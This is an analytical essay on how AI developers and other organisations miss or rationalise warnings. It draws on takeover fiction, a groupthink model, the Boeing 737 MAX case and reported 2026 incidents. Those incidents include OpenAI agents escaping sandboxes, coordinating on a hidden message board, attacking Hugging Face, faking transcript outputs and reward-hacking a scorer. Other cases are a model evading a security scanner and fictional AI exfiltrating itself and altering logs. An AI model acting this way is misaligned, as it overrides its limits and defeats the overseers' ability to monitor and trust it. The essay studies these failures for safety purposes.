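In Joshua Clymer's story, which Cognitive Revolution carries, the company that built U3 is four months ahead of one rival and seven months ahead of another. If a two-month pause shortens its lead by two months, the company could spend that time investigating U3 and still be two months ahead. The same pause would erase OpenBrain's lead. The race is therefore a weaker excuse in Clymer's story, though his company could not have been sure that two months would be enough.

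In *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, a story on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky (2023) presents the same argument as a conversation between two people, A and B. Karnofsky is a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. In the story, companies train their AIs against every kind of misbehaviour they discover. A wants to build a model ten times as large as any existing one, but B is afraid that AI could defeat humanity.

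A used to worry about that too, but now has a chart on which the number of worrying incidents falls sharply as models become more powerful. A extends the line and concludes that a large enough model should essentially never cause trouble. B points out that the AIs may be getting better at not being caught. When A asks for evidence, B says the company should be showing that the risk is low.

A then stops defending the chart and argues that caution would be pointless, because a less cautious company would go ahead anyway. B suggests asking the government to regulate everyone, and A answers that other countries would catch up. B asks for tighter security, so that those countries can't steal the company's code, but A won't spend the time. Finally, B asks for a bigger share of the budget for safety research, and A refuses.

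Someone can consistently believe both that a model is safe and that the company would have to build it even if it weren't. Lawyers often argue this way. But people who accepted a 30 percent risk would be eager to reduce it if they could do so with little sacrifice. In the example above, suppose that extra safety work cut the company's risk from 0.3 to 0.2 but gave the rival a chance x of winning first. The expected loss would be 20 × (1 − x) + 70 × x, which is below 30 as long as x is less than 0.2. The company should do the work unless it raises the rival's chances by 20 percentage points or more. A doesn't ask how much any of B's proposals would slow the company down, which suggests that A isn't treating the danger as real.

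A's answer about security is the strangest, since A's case depends on staying ahead of other countries. OpenBrain has the same blind spot in early 2026. Its executives know that theft of their model could speed up Chinese research by nearly 50 percent, yet the company mostly prevents its security team from adopting policies that would slow its own research. People worried mainly about China would surely accept some delay to stop it from taking the model.

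Later in Karnofsky's story, the warnings become much more obvious. AIs inside a bank switch off its security so that another AI can rob it. A party devoted to AI rights takes over a small country, apparently with the help of people AIs have bribed or manipulated. Many people call for an immediate halt, but others describe the incidents as "anomalies" and say their country has to stay ahead. By the time anyone works out what happened in one incident, developers have greatly improved the AI responsible.

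Karnofsky didn't expect the details to come true. In a later post, *Success without dignity*, he calls this his "failure story" and says there is a nontrivial chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the world prepares very little. The conversation shows how the arguments fit together, but we can't learn from it how often real executives make them or whether A sincerely trusts the chart.

### How denial spreads through a group

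The economist Roland Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, modelled when members of a committee will share a colleague's self-deception instead of correcting it. In his model, one person's denial can make the truth more painful for everyone else to face, so they become more likely to deny it too. This can happen even if everyone has the same information and nobody is under pressure to conform.

The model has four steps.

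1. Everyone in a group sees the same early news about a joint project. It is good with probability q and bad otherwise.
2. Each person either accepts bad news or denies it, by ignoring it, forgetting it or explaining it away. They needn't do this consciously.
3. Each person decides whether to work on the project, which takes effort. While they wait for the result, they feel hope or dread depending on what they believe.
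4. The project pays off, for better or worse.

The payoff to each person is:

payoff = θ × [α × own effort + (1 − α) × average effort of the others]

The value of the work, θ, is θH if the news was good and a lower figure, θL, if it was bad. A share α of a person's payoff depends on their own effort, and the rest depends on everyone else's.

People who get bad news about a project can accept it and stop working, but then live with the dread, or deny it and stay hopeful while continuing work they should stop. The balance between acceptance and denial depends on whether their colleagues' work is still useful after the bad news.

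If effort still benefits the group when conditions are bad (θL is positive), one member's denial can help the others. A sports team that refuses to believe it is losing may play harder, which is good for every member. The others' optimism makes the situation less bad, so each player can face the score more easily and has less reason to deny it. Denial is therefore self-limiting in such a group, and Bénabou regards some of it as valuable morale.

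If θL is negative, further work does harm. Colleagues who deny the news add to the damage, so anyone who accepts it must expect a worse future. Denial therefore becomes more tempting as more people do it, which Bénabou calls "Mutually Assured Delusion".

Suppose the work is worth 10 after good news and −10 after bad, the news is good 80 percent of the time, and 80 percent of each person's payoff depends on colleagues. Effort costs 1, hope and dread count for a quarter as much as the final result, and denial itself takes no effort. After bad news, Bénabou's equations then give one member of the group these choices:

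| | If colleagues accept the news | If colleagues deny it |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff that someone who accepts it expects | 0 | −8 |
| Comfort gained by denying it | 3 | 4 |
| Cost of the mistaken work | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Better choice | Accept it | Deny it |

Denial does the same harm whether a person's colleagues are realists or in denial, but it comforts her more when they are in denial, because the truth she is avoiding is much worse. This holds even though a person who habitually denies bad news knows that any good news she remembers may originally have been bad. The same people could therefore settle into either realism or denial, and would then have no reason to change.

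A group can have both of these stable patterns when

(1 − q)(θH − θL) < (1 − α)(−θL)

provided that hope and dread matter to its members enough, but not too much. The left side measures the temptation to deny bad news that exists whatever colleagues do. The right side is the harm that deluded colleagues can cause. In the example, the left side is 0.2 × 20 = 4 and the right side is 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the condition holds. If only 30 percent of each person's payoff depended on colleagues, the right side would be 3 and the condition would fail.

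Bénabou concludes that collective denial is most likely in ventures with a profitable upside, a small chance of disaster and few ways for their members to get out. OpenBrain fits this description unusually well. A researcher who believes the memo can resign, but if Agent-4 takes over she will suffer as much as those who stayed. Her fate depends almost entirely on what other people do. If they were about to stop, believing the memo would be fairly easy, since the company would have caught the problem in time, but once they have decided to continue, believing it means expecting a disaster that she can't prevent.

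The model also predicts that denial spreads mainly from the top down. A worker may lose her job if her manager is too optimistic, but the manager loses little if she is, so the manager's attitude to bad news affects the worker's much more than the reverse. When OpenBrain's leaders accept that quick fixes have dealt with Agent-4, they make it harder for their staff to keep believing otherwise.

Once people have committed themselves, a warning takes away their hope without giving them anything useful to do, so they may refuse to listen or try to silence whoever brings it. They would be better off agreeing to protect whistleblowers before any bad news arrives, because they have less to gain from denying bad news if they know it will keep coming back. By this reasoning, OpenBrain needed protections for its alignment team before anyone found an anomaly in Agent-4.

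This is a theory of how denial could spread, and Bénabou acknowledged that nobody had yet formally studied motivated thinking across a whole firm. People also respond to dread differently. OpenBrain's safety researchers face the same future as everyone else and still warn of the danger. Very bad news can also sometimes shock a group out of its denial, because the consequences of continuing would be so bad, though in Bénabou's model this is less likely when the members' fates are closely tied.

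Bénabou cites one study that helps to separate sincere delusion from cynical gambling. Cheng and colleagues (2012) looked at how managers who packaged mortgages into securities bought and sold their own homes around the 2008 financial crisis. These managers were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the market than property lawyers or financial analysts who covered other industries, and slower to sell when prices fell. They seem to have believed in the boom, since people who expected a crash and were gambling with other people's money would be unlikely to have bet their own on rising prices. The finding counts against the idea that people in a reckless industry must secretly know better, though it doesn't prove that the managers picked up the belief from one another.

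### Boeing and its rival

Boeing's development of the 737 MAX is a real case of a company receiving warnings while racing a competitor. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) draws on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews. Staff of the committee's Democratic majority wrote it, and it strongly criticizes both Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the aircraft as safe. Both have suggested that the certification complied with the regulations.

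Boeing was under heavy financial pressure to compete with Airbus's new A320neo. It updated the 737, a design from the 1960s, with larger engines in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To compensate, engineers added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, though the aircraft had two. In both crashes, a faulty reading made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

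Boeing also wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. Southwest had placed 200 firm orders and held options on 191 more, so the discount could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. Managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room to remind people of the schedule.

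Employees had noticed most of the important problems before the first crash.

| When | What people at Boeing found or asked | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result "catastrophic" | Boeing kept the finding in its internal documents, and the House investigators found no sign that it told the FAA |
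| December 2015 | An employee asked whether the failure of one sensor could set off MCAS | Boeing kept the single-sensor design |
| March 2016 | Engineers needed MCAS to have more power at low speeds | Managers approved the change, and Boeing did not redo its analysis of what could fail |
| June 2016 | After a test flight, employees raised faulty sensor readings and repeated activation | Colleagues discounted their concerns |
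| August 2017 | An alert that should warn pilots when the two sensors disagree did not work on most of the aircraft | Boeing put off the repair until 2020 and went on delivering aircraft without telling airlines |

There is strong evidence that Boeing concealed things it knew, which can be explained without self-deception. In 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system because, according to the minutes of their meeting, emphasising that it was new might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". In 2016, within hours of approving the more powerful version, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed didn't know about the more powerful version, although the House investigators couldn't tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. Boeing also knew for more than a year that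 the alert was broken, and still gave Lion Air, the Indonesian airline, a manual that described it as working.

Other decisions look like deliberate trade-offs. Boeing cut 2,000 hours from one programme of electronics tests to save money. Managers rejected an extra airspeed indicator partly because of its cost and partly because it might have led the FAA to require simulator training. In 2018 Ed Pierson, a supervisor at the factory, told the head of the 737 programme that the military would halt production over safety problems like those he was seeing there. Pierson says the manager replied that the military wasn't a profit-making organisation. If so, the manager understood the warning but thought profit outweighed it.

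It is much harder to show that anyone at Boeing held a motivated belief. The best candidate is the assumption that pilots would cope if MCAS went wrong. The FAA assumed in its guidance that they would react within four seconds, but a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten. That result appeared in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, so the company had not lost it. Accepting that ordinary pilots might be just as slow would have strengthened the case for simulator training, which Boeing had strong financial reasons to avoid.

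After the test flight in June 2016, an engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague replied, "I don't think this is safety", except that a pilot might fight MCAS and gradually end up with the aircraft badly out of balance. This was almost exactly what happened in the crashes. Because the message was private, it probably reflects what the colleague thought, which a press release might not. But we can't tell from it whether a motive influenced his reasoning or he made an honest mistake.

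Some senior people seem not to have known about MCAS's problems. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved the stronger version of MCAS in 2016. He later told investigators that he hadn't known that it used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that the test pilot had reacted so slowly. He said he had relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom formally reported to him. Boeing had rewarded him with stock for keeping to the schedule, which gave him a motive not to ask questions but isn't evidence that he avoided asking them.

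In 2016, Boeing surveyed the employees whom the FAA allows to check the company's designs on the agency's behalf. Of those who answered, 39 percent perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent were worried about what would happen to them if they reported it. These figures explain how warnings could fail to reach the regulator, but they are weaker evidence of what people believed. An employee who sees a danger and is afraid to mention it has not deceived herself, and she might need only a safe way to report it. That would not help the people in Bénabou's model, because they have stopped seeing the danger.

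The comparison with OpenBrain also shows how much the case for continuing depends on the claim that a rival is more dangerous. Boeing stood to lose sales to Airbus, but slowing down would not have exposed passengers to a worse aircraft. In the earlier calculation, the equivalent is setting the risk from the rival's model to zero. Even if the rival was 80 percent likely to win, the expected loss from pausing would then be 0.8 × 30 = 24, compared with 30 from continuing, so the company should pause. Unlike Boeing, an AI developer can argue that pausing would expose people to a more dangerous product, and it has a strong incentive to believe that its rivals are careless.

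After the first crash, the FAA faced a decision much like the oversight committee's. In December 2018, its staff estimated that without a repair to MCAS there could be 15 more fatal crashes over the lifetime of the fleet, killing more than 2,900 people. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. If the 15 crashes were spread evenly over, say, 30 years, there would be one every two years, or about a 12 percent chance of a crash in any three months. The real chance was probably lower because few of the aircraft were in service yet, and officials may have expected the repair to arrive before another crash.

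The second crash came three months after the estimate. Anyone who had read the estimate and chosen to wait had knowingly taken a risk. But the FAA's head of aviation safety, Ali Bahrami, told House investigators a year later that he wasn't familiar with the details of the analysis. In public, the agency had said that it didn't have the data to justify grounding the aircraft.

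## How AI companies have handled warnings about their own models

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. Three times in the previous six weeks, OpenAI's staff had noticed parts of the behaviour that led to the break-in, and each time the work either continued or soon restarted. This is the closest real event so far to the missed warnings in the takeover stories.

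### What OpenAI's staff saw

OpenAI published its account in a technical report on August 26 and in a shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In May, the company was training several research models by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. Each agent, a copy of a model working on a task with software tools, was supposed to stay in its own sandbox, and many had no internet access. Some of their tasks depended on files they couldn't reach. One agent left a note on a shared server that supplied software packages, asking if any other agent had a missing file. Others found such notes and wrote their own, so the server became a message board. By May 26, agents had also found a way to reach the internet through the server.

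Around that date, an internal team saw several cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. OpenAI doesn't say how the team interpreted this or whom they told.

On June 27, a security monitor raised an alarm about agents probing other machines on the research network. On-call staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. They worked out that agents were using the package server as a message board and a way into the rest of the network, but said the run did not need to be stopped. Agents had gained administrator control of the server the day before.

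Late on July 4, the agents' traffic made the server fail. Responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that something had taken control of the server. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the route they had found and reported the flaw to the software's maker. Rebuilding the server wiped the message board. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7. Within about a day, agents were on the internet again, and on July 8 they started a new board.

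According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the July 5 response did not know about the message board or realise what communication between the agents meant. But the on-call staff had identified the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen it in use about a month before that.

Between July 11 and July 13, the agents took over parts of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. A monitor flagged agents' activity inside OpenAI on July 19, and a day later investigators found evidence that OpenAI's own agents were the attackers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI had gone a week without knowing.

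The delay also affected what the models learned. The main model in the attack had trained during the weeks when the message board and the internet connection were available. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating. One agent, told to recreate a program it couldn't see, broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and got a high score. During one of the model's training runs, agents probed their surroundings more and more often, and the worst kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply. If somebody had acted on the May sighting, OpenAI might have stopped rewarding this behaviour as well as closing the hole.

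Broken test questions also contributed. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and the test's creators had suggested that some were impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the incident.

### What outsiders could examine

OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, and Redwood Research to study its agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in six days at the company's offices. Ajeya Cotra, who had earlier imagined Magma's researchers struggling to tell whether Alex was honest, read transcripts of real agents for the investigation.

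About 1,200 agents used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Around 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They attacked mainly to learn how to fool an automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would read their transcripts to check how they had got ExploitGym's answers. Early accounts assumed that they wanted the answers themselves, but the agents had worked out how to generate those within hours of finding one another.

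Some agents also learned to fake their own records. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained a command whose recorded output was false, because the agent had secretly run something else. All the fakes the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. When agents explained why they wanted to alter a transcript, they said they wanted to trick the automated scorer. In a separate summary, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

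The investigators had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions about the agents and the test they were taking. The agreement left out how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked and how OpenAI responded. Nearly all the investigators' data dated from July 7 or later. They therefore couldn't assess the May sighting or the June 27 decision, and what outsiders know about either comes from OpenAI.

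OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report, though they say that, except where noted, this removed nothing important to their conclusions. They couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI had also made unavailable to its own researchers. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in computing credit.

The transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues had to use AI agents to read most of them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One of the attackers had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless-looking description, and Sol's write-up didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators didn't catch Sol lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

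The investigators were also under some pressure to be charitable. They knew that a harsh report might make other companies less willing to invite outsiders in, and they acknowledge that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. This admission makes them more believable, but it also shows how a voluntary investigation can soften bad news without anyone being dishonest.

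### Which mistake was it?

The agents' skill at hiding explains little about why their cheating went unnoticed. They wrote openly about it in their chains of thought. OpenAI already had automated monitors for reading such reasoning and used them on many of its training runs and on most of its staff's coding agents, but it hadn't arranged for them or anything else to read the reasoning from these tests.

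OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This test probably overstates how well the monitors work, because the company used what it learned from this incident to improve their detection of this kind of behaviour. An unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour would be harder to catch.

The June 27 decision could plausibly have been an honest misreading of the evidence. ExploitGym is a hacking test, and OpenAI runs it with some safeguards switched off to measure what a model can do. Anyone on call that day would have expected to see hacking, so an alarm about agents probing a network was fairly weak evidence that something was wrong. The message board was stronger evidence, because no task required one and agents in separate sandboxes were supposed to have no contact. But an engineer whose job is to look for intruders and outages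 might have regarded it as an odd side effect.

If the staff let the run continue because stopping it would have been unwelcome, they were explaining the evidence away. Nothing OpenAI has published shows that they did this, but a company would probably leave an embarrassing message out of its own account, so the absence of one is weak evidence that they didn't. The House investigators who studied Boeing could read its internal records, and somebody may eventually read OpenAI's. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general has issued a subpoena, and that 15 states had earlier told the company to preserve its documents.

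The restart on July 7 looks a little more like a knowing gamble. Responders already knew that agents had taken over a server, and the tests were running again two days after responders took it offline. However, they had repaired the flaws they knew about. The restart was a knowing gamble only if someone who approved it thought the agents might well get out again, and OpenAI's account doesn't mention anyone who did.

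A more mundane explanation, that OpenAI lacked clear procedures for this kind of incident, has the most support. In its plan for preventing another one, OpenAI promises to define which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may pause a run or approve restarting it. This suggests that not everyone knew the answers in June. OpenAI also acknowledges that the agents' behaviour didn't fit its usual categories of safety and security incidents. On July 5, the responders treated it as a break-in and responded accordingly. An alignment researcher might have asked why isolated agents were writing to one another, and whether training was teaching them to.

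The three sightings therefore resemble the case of the manager who closes each file before opening the next. One team knew about the internet access in May, on-call staff knew about the message board in June, and the leaders knew about the hijacked server in July. Nobody seems to have connected the three. Vaughan's normalization of deviance fits less well, because a group can't get used to something most of its members haven't heard of.

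OpenAI's leaders could have made clear who had the authority to stop a test, so the confusion doesn't excuse them. They had good reason to decide this in advance, because the company was training agents to be unusually persistent and testing how well they could hack. The company's two accounts differ slightly about blame. OpenAI writes in the technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, and in the summary that they "should have".

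### The flattering update

OpenAI had overruled a quieter warning the year before, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged rash decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had launched a model update because the update did well on automated tests and users in a trial liked it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide on the launch measured flattery. One of the changes in the update was to reward the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up.

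Users' approval should not have outweighed the testers' unease, because people tend to like being flattered. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trial goes well 90 percent of the time for a flattering model and 60 percent of the time for one that doesn't flatter, and that expert testers feel uneasy about half of flattering models and a tenth of the others. If staff initially think there is a 10 percent chance that the model is flattering users, a successful trial should raise that to about 14 percent, and the testers' unease should then raise it to about 45 percent. The successful trial is evidence of flattery, so it is not a reason to discount the testers.

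OpenAI wanted to release the update, so this could have been wishful thinking. But many companies have a policy of trusting measurements over hunches, even when the measurements are bad news. One would have to know whether OpenAI would have released an update that testers loved but that had poor numbers. If not, the company was biased towards numbers, and not necessarily towards launching.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to let concerns of this kind block a launch even when the measurements looked good. But the promise applied only to launches, so it did not cover the model that led the attack on Hugging Face, which the company never intended to launch.

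### Are companies too kind to their models?

Three months before he helped investigate the attack, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued that people at AI companies think too well of their models. He made the same complaint about system cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models. In his experience, models oversold their work, played down problems and claimed to have finished when they hadn't, especially on long, difficult tasks whose results were hard to check.

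Honesty training would be expected to work worst on those tasks. An employee who mostly gives a model short programming jobs with automatic tests would seldom see the problem and could sincerely believe that the model was honest. That mistake would come from unrepresentative experience and would not require wishful thinking.

Greenblatt acknowledged that much of his evidence came from using the models himself rather than from controlled measurement. Also, a model that doesn't mention a problem may not have noticed it, which would make the model careless rather than dishonest.

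METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is more systematic. It lists 44 cases in which an agent acted clearly against its user's intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both went beyond what it was allowed to do and tried to hide something. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. METR found 18 of the cases in its own tests and took 24 from public documents, and companies shared the other two anonymously.

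Anthropic's system cards supplied 21 of the 44 examples, which complicates Greenblatt's complaint. A company that wanted to hide its models' faults would not have published so many, although a system card can describe incidents frankly and still give too favorable an overall picture of the model. Anthropic may have more entries because it disclosed more, so the total can't be used to rank companies.

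Some people at the companies do take the warnings seriously. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, as writing that no lab had a robust solution and that companies should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to them.

METR notes that no agent on its list effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case if companies had applied it. The same was true of OpenAI's tests. But an agent that erased the evidence would be unlikely to appear on a list of known incidents, and METR can't rule out much worse cases that companies missed or didn't disclose.

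### Anthropic's models and their excuses

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

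Anthropic concluded that the models had behaved in a misaligned way, because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It could easily have argued instead that the models believed what people had told them and that only the setup was at fault. It found no attempt at concealment by the models in the four cases. In October, after studying the separate accident at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic called Mythos 5's conduct there "a severe form of dishonesty".

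One of OpenAI's agents reasoned in a similar way. According to OpenAI, the agent told itself that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Then another agent wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and went ahead, though the second agent had no authority to give it.

In these cases, the models explained evidence away, and Anthropic refused to do so on their behalf. Its findings don't show whether any of its staff had missed earlier signs. Anthropic made these findings after the models had entered other people's systems. It made its first disclosure on July 30, nine days after OpenAI's.

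### Stopping before and after the harm

OpenAI did stop in response to one set of warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, which a limited group of staff had started to use. A user told the model to post some results only on Slack, the company's internal chat. But the model had also read a public benchmark's instructions to submit results on GitHub, so it spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox and posted them there. In another case, it split a login token in two so that a security scanner wouldn't recognise it.

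OpenAI paused access to the model. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that could interrupt the model's work. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It then let staff use the model again, several weeks before publishing this account on July 20.

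This counts against the idea that OpenAI's staff generally ignored bad news, since they responded well to one sandbox escape within a few months of responding badly to others. The most obvious difference is that OpenAI was monitoring this model's use but not the reasoning of agents taking ExploitGym. Money may also have mattered, since taking one model away from a small group of users probably costs less than interrupting a large research programme.

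OpenAI made its bigger changes after the attack. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. It had also extended its monitoring to all training and tests in which models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, which added roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. It reported great cost and delays to its research.

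It also shifted the burden of proof. If a monitor reports that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, or they are expected to pause the work. On the night before the Challenger launch, by contrast, Thiokol's engineers had to prove that launching was unsafe. Under this rule, the on-call staff on June 27 would have had no grounds for calling the alarm false, because they had confirmed that the agents' activity was real. But a monitor would first have had to rate the activity as critical.

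Fortune (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that a model's written reasoning might not reveal its real aims. He said the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide those aims.

The second reason OpenAI gave for the August pause was preliminary evidence that Astra, a model then in development, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, a set of voluntary safety commitments. In July, Fortune (2026) had reported that the framework requires the company to "halt further development" at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI continued smaller training runs, which falls short of a halt. Its defence is that Astra only might have reached the level. But OpenAI itself decides when a model has reached it, and a company under pressure to continue could delay that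 decision for a long time.

The next pause is better evidence that OpenAI had changed. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company says it stopped training and testing its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In late May, staff had seen a similar sign when agents reached the internet from their sandboxes, but OpenAI had continued training and testing. The difference by September was that OpenAI's agents had attacked another company and the public knew about it.

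### Letting outsiders in

According to Platformer, OpenAI published far more about the attack than the law required. It had been under pressure to do so. Fortune (2026) reported in July that executives at other AI companies were demanding details and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions the day before the company promised a technical report. Forlini says the finished report left out the exact instructions OpenAI's researchers gave the agents.

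European law may not fill the gap. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but The Next Web explains that the duty applies once a model is on the market, which the main model in the attack never was.

In The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR says that to find the causes of such an incident, investigators should be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples of the same behaviour. At OpenAI, METR's own staff spoke to nine researchers in some depth, but could not run the models or search the training data.

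The companies have since offered outsiders longer periods of access. In October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and that it could require narrow redactions to their reports but could not veto them. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as organisations that would work inside the company.

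Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for embedding outside evaluators. Outside testers used to see a model shortly before its release, but the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier, and a test of the finished product could not have caught it.

Many safety researchers think OpenAI's new safety programme falls far short of what the company promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) is glad that OpenAI voluntarily invited credible organisations. But he points out that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged on September 12 to give evaluators the same access as employees, and that the agreements with them don't provide this.

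Two of the assessors have described their work. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will spend four months studying whether training encourages models to undermine human control, and whether anyone could detect this from the models' reasoning. Apollo may also tell the public what limits it worked under. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the tests OpenAI uses to look for deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

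Apollo's study could have found the rising rate of cheating in May and June if its team had been there with access to the right training run. But both assignments are about models and tests, and neither covers what happens when an on-call engineer sees agents writing to one another and has to decide whether to stop the run.

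## Whether real developers would be as careless as the fictional ones

A takeover story would end early if the developer noticed the danger and switched the AI off, so a sceptic can reasonably suspect that fictional developers miss or disregard the evidence because the plot requires it. The story of Sable in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a useful test, because Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have explained why they made Sable's developer, Galvanic, behave as it does.

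### What Galvanic checks and what it misses

Galvanic trains Sable with new methods, so nobody knows in advance what it will be able to do. Sable remembers what it learns, thinks better the more chips it runs on, and reasons in lists of 16,384 numbers instead of words. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written by the makers of a video version, quotes the book's figures for a single sixteen-hour run. The run contains over a trillion of these lists, and if each were worth only one English word, a person would need 14,000 years to think them all.

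Since nobody can read that much, Galvanic relies on automatic checks. Other AIs supervise Sable, and honeypots tempt it with fake chances to misbehave. The company has also used half a dozen "clever tricks" to train its models not to escape, but it has validated the tricks only on earlier models.

According to SuperSummary, Sable uses about 13,000 of its parallel lines of thought for mathematics during the overnight run, and the rest to gather knowledge and improve how it thinks. Once its concepts have changed, the trick that should raise an alarm fails to do so, and the company trains on the night's work and releases the model without discovering Sable's plan.

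Galvanic gets few further chances. Copies of Sable on customers' networks begin to coordinate, steal the eight-terabyte file that contains the model, and run a copy on 2,000 chips that nobody monitors. Sable later breaks into Galvanic, replaces a smaller, soon-to-be-released model with one it designed, and alters the logs to hide the change. Some months later, a virus Sable designed escapes from an institute in San Francisco. The authorities arrest a researcher whose AI, according to its logs, had repeatedly warned him against the project. Robots replace the workers who die. Three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable learns how to redesign itself.

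Hardly anyone at Galvanic explains away a sign of dishonesty. The nearest thing to one is Sable's new way of thinking, which "the AI interpreters haven't made much sense of yet", in the book's words as quoted in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025). Jakub Kraus, a journalist, thinks more cautious researchers could have acted on this. Galvanic was certainly reckless to train on sixteen hours of thought that nobody could read and then sell the result, but its engineers received no warning that they had to explain away.

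In the video version, Sable reasons in text, as today's models do. AI in Context changed this partly to show that a takeover might not need a major technical breakthrough. The change also makes the developers harder to excuse, because they could have read Sable's plan. Real developers have already missed plans written in plain text, as OpenAI did before the attack on Hugging Face.

### Careful, but not careful enough

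In *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?*, on the book's companion website, Yudkowsky and Soares say they put Galvanic at the more paranoid end of the range. If the company had taken no precautions, they explain, readers might have thought Sable won only because the authors were cynical about AI companies. They guess that real companies are less careful than Galvanic and take only the precautions that don't slow them down at all. They add that the most reckless company matters most, because a superintelligence still gets built if three companies refuse to build one and a fourth goes ahead.

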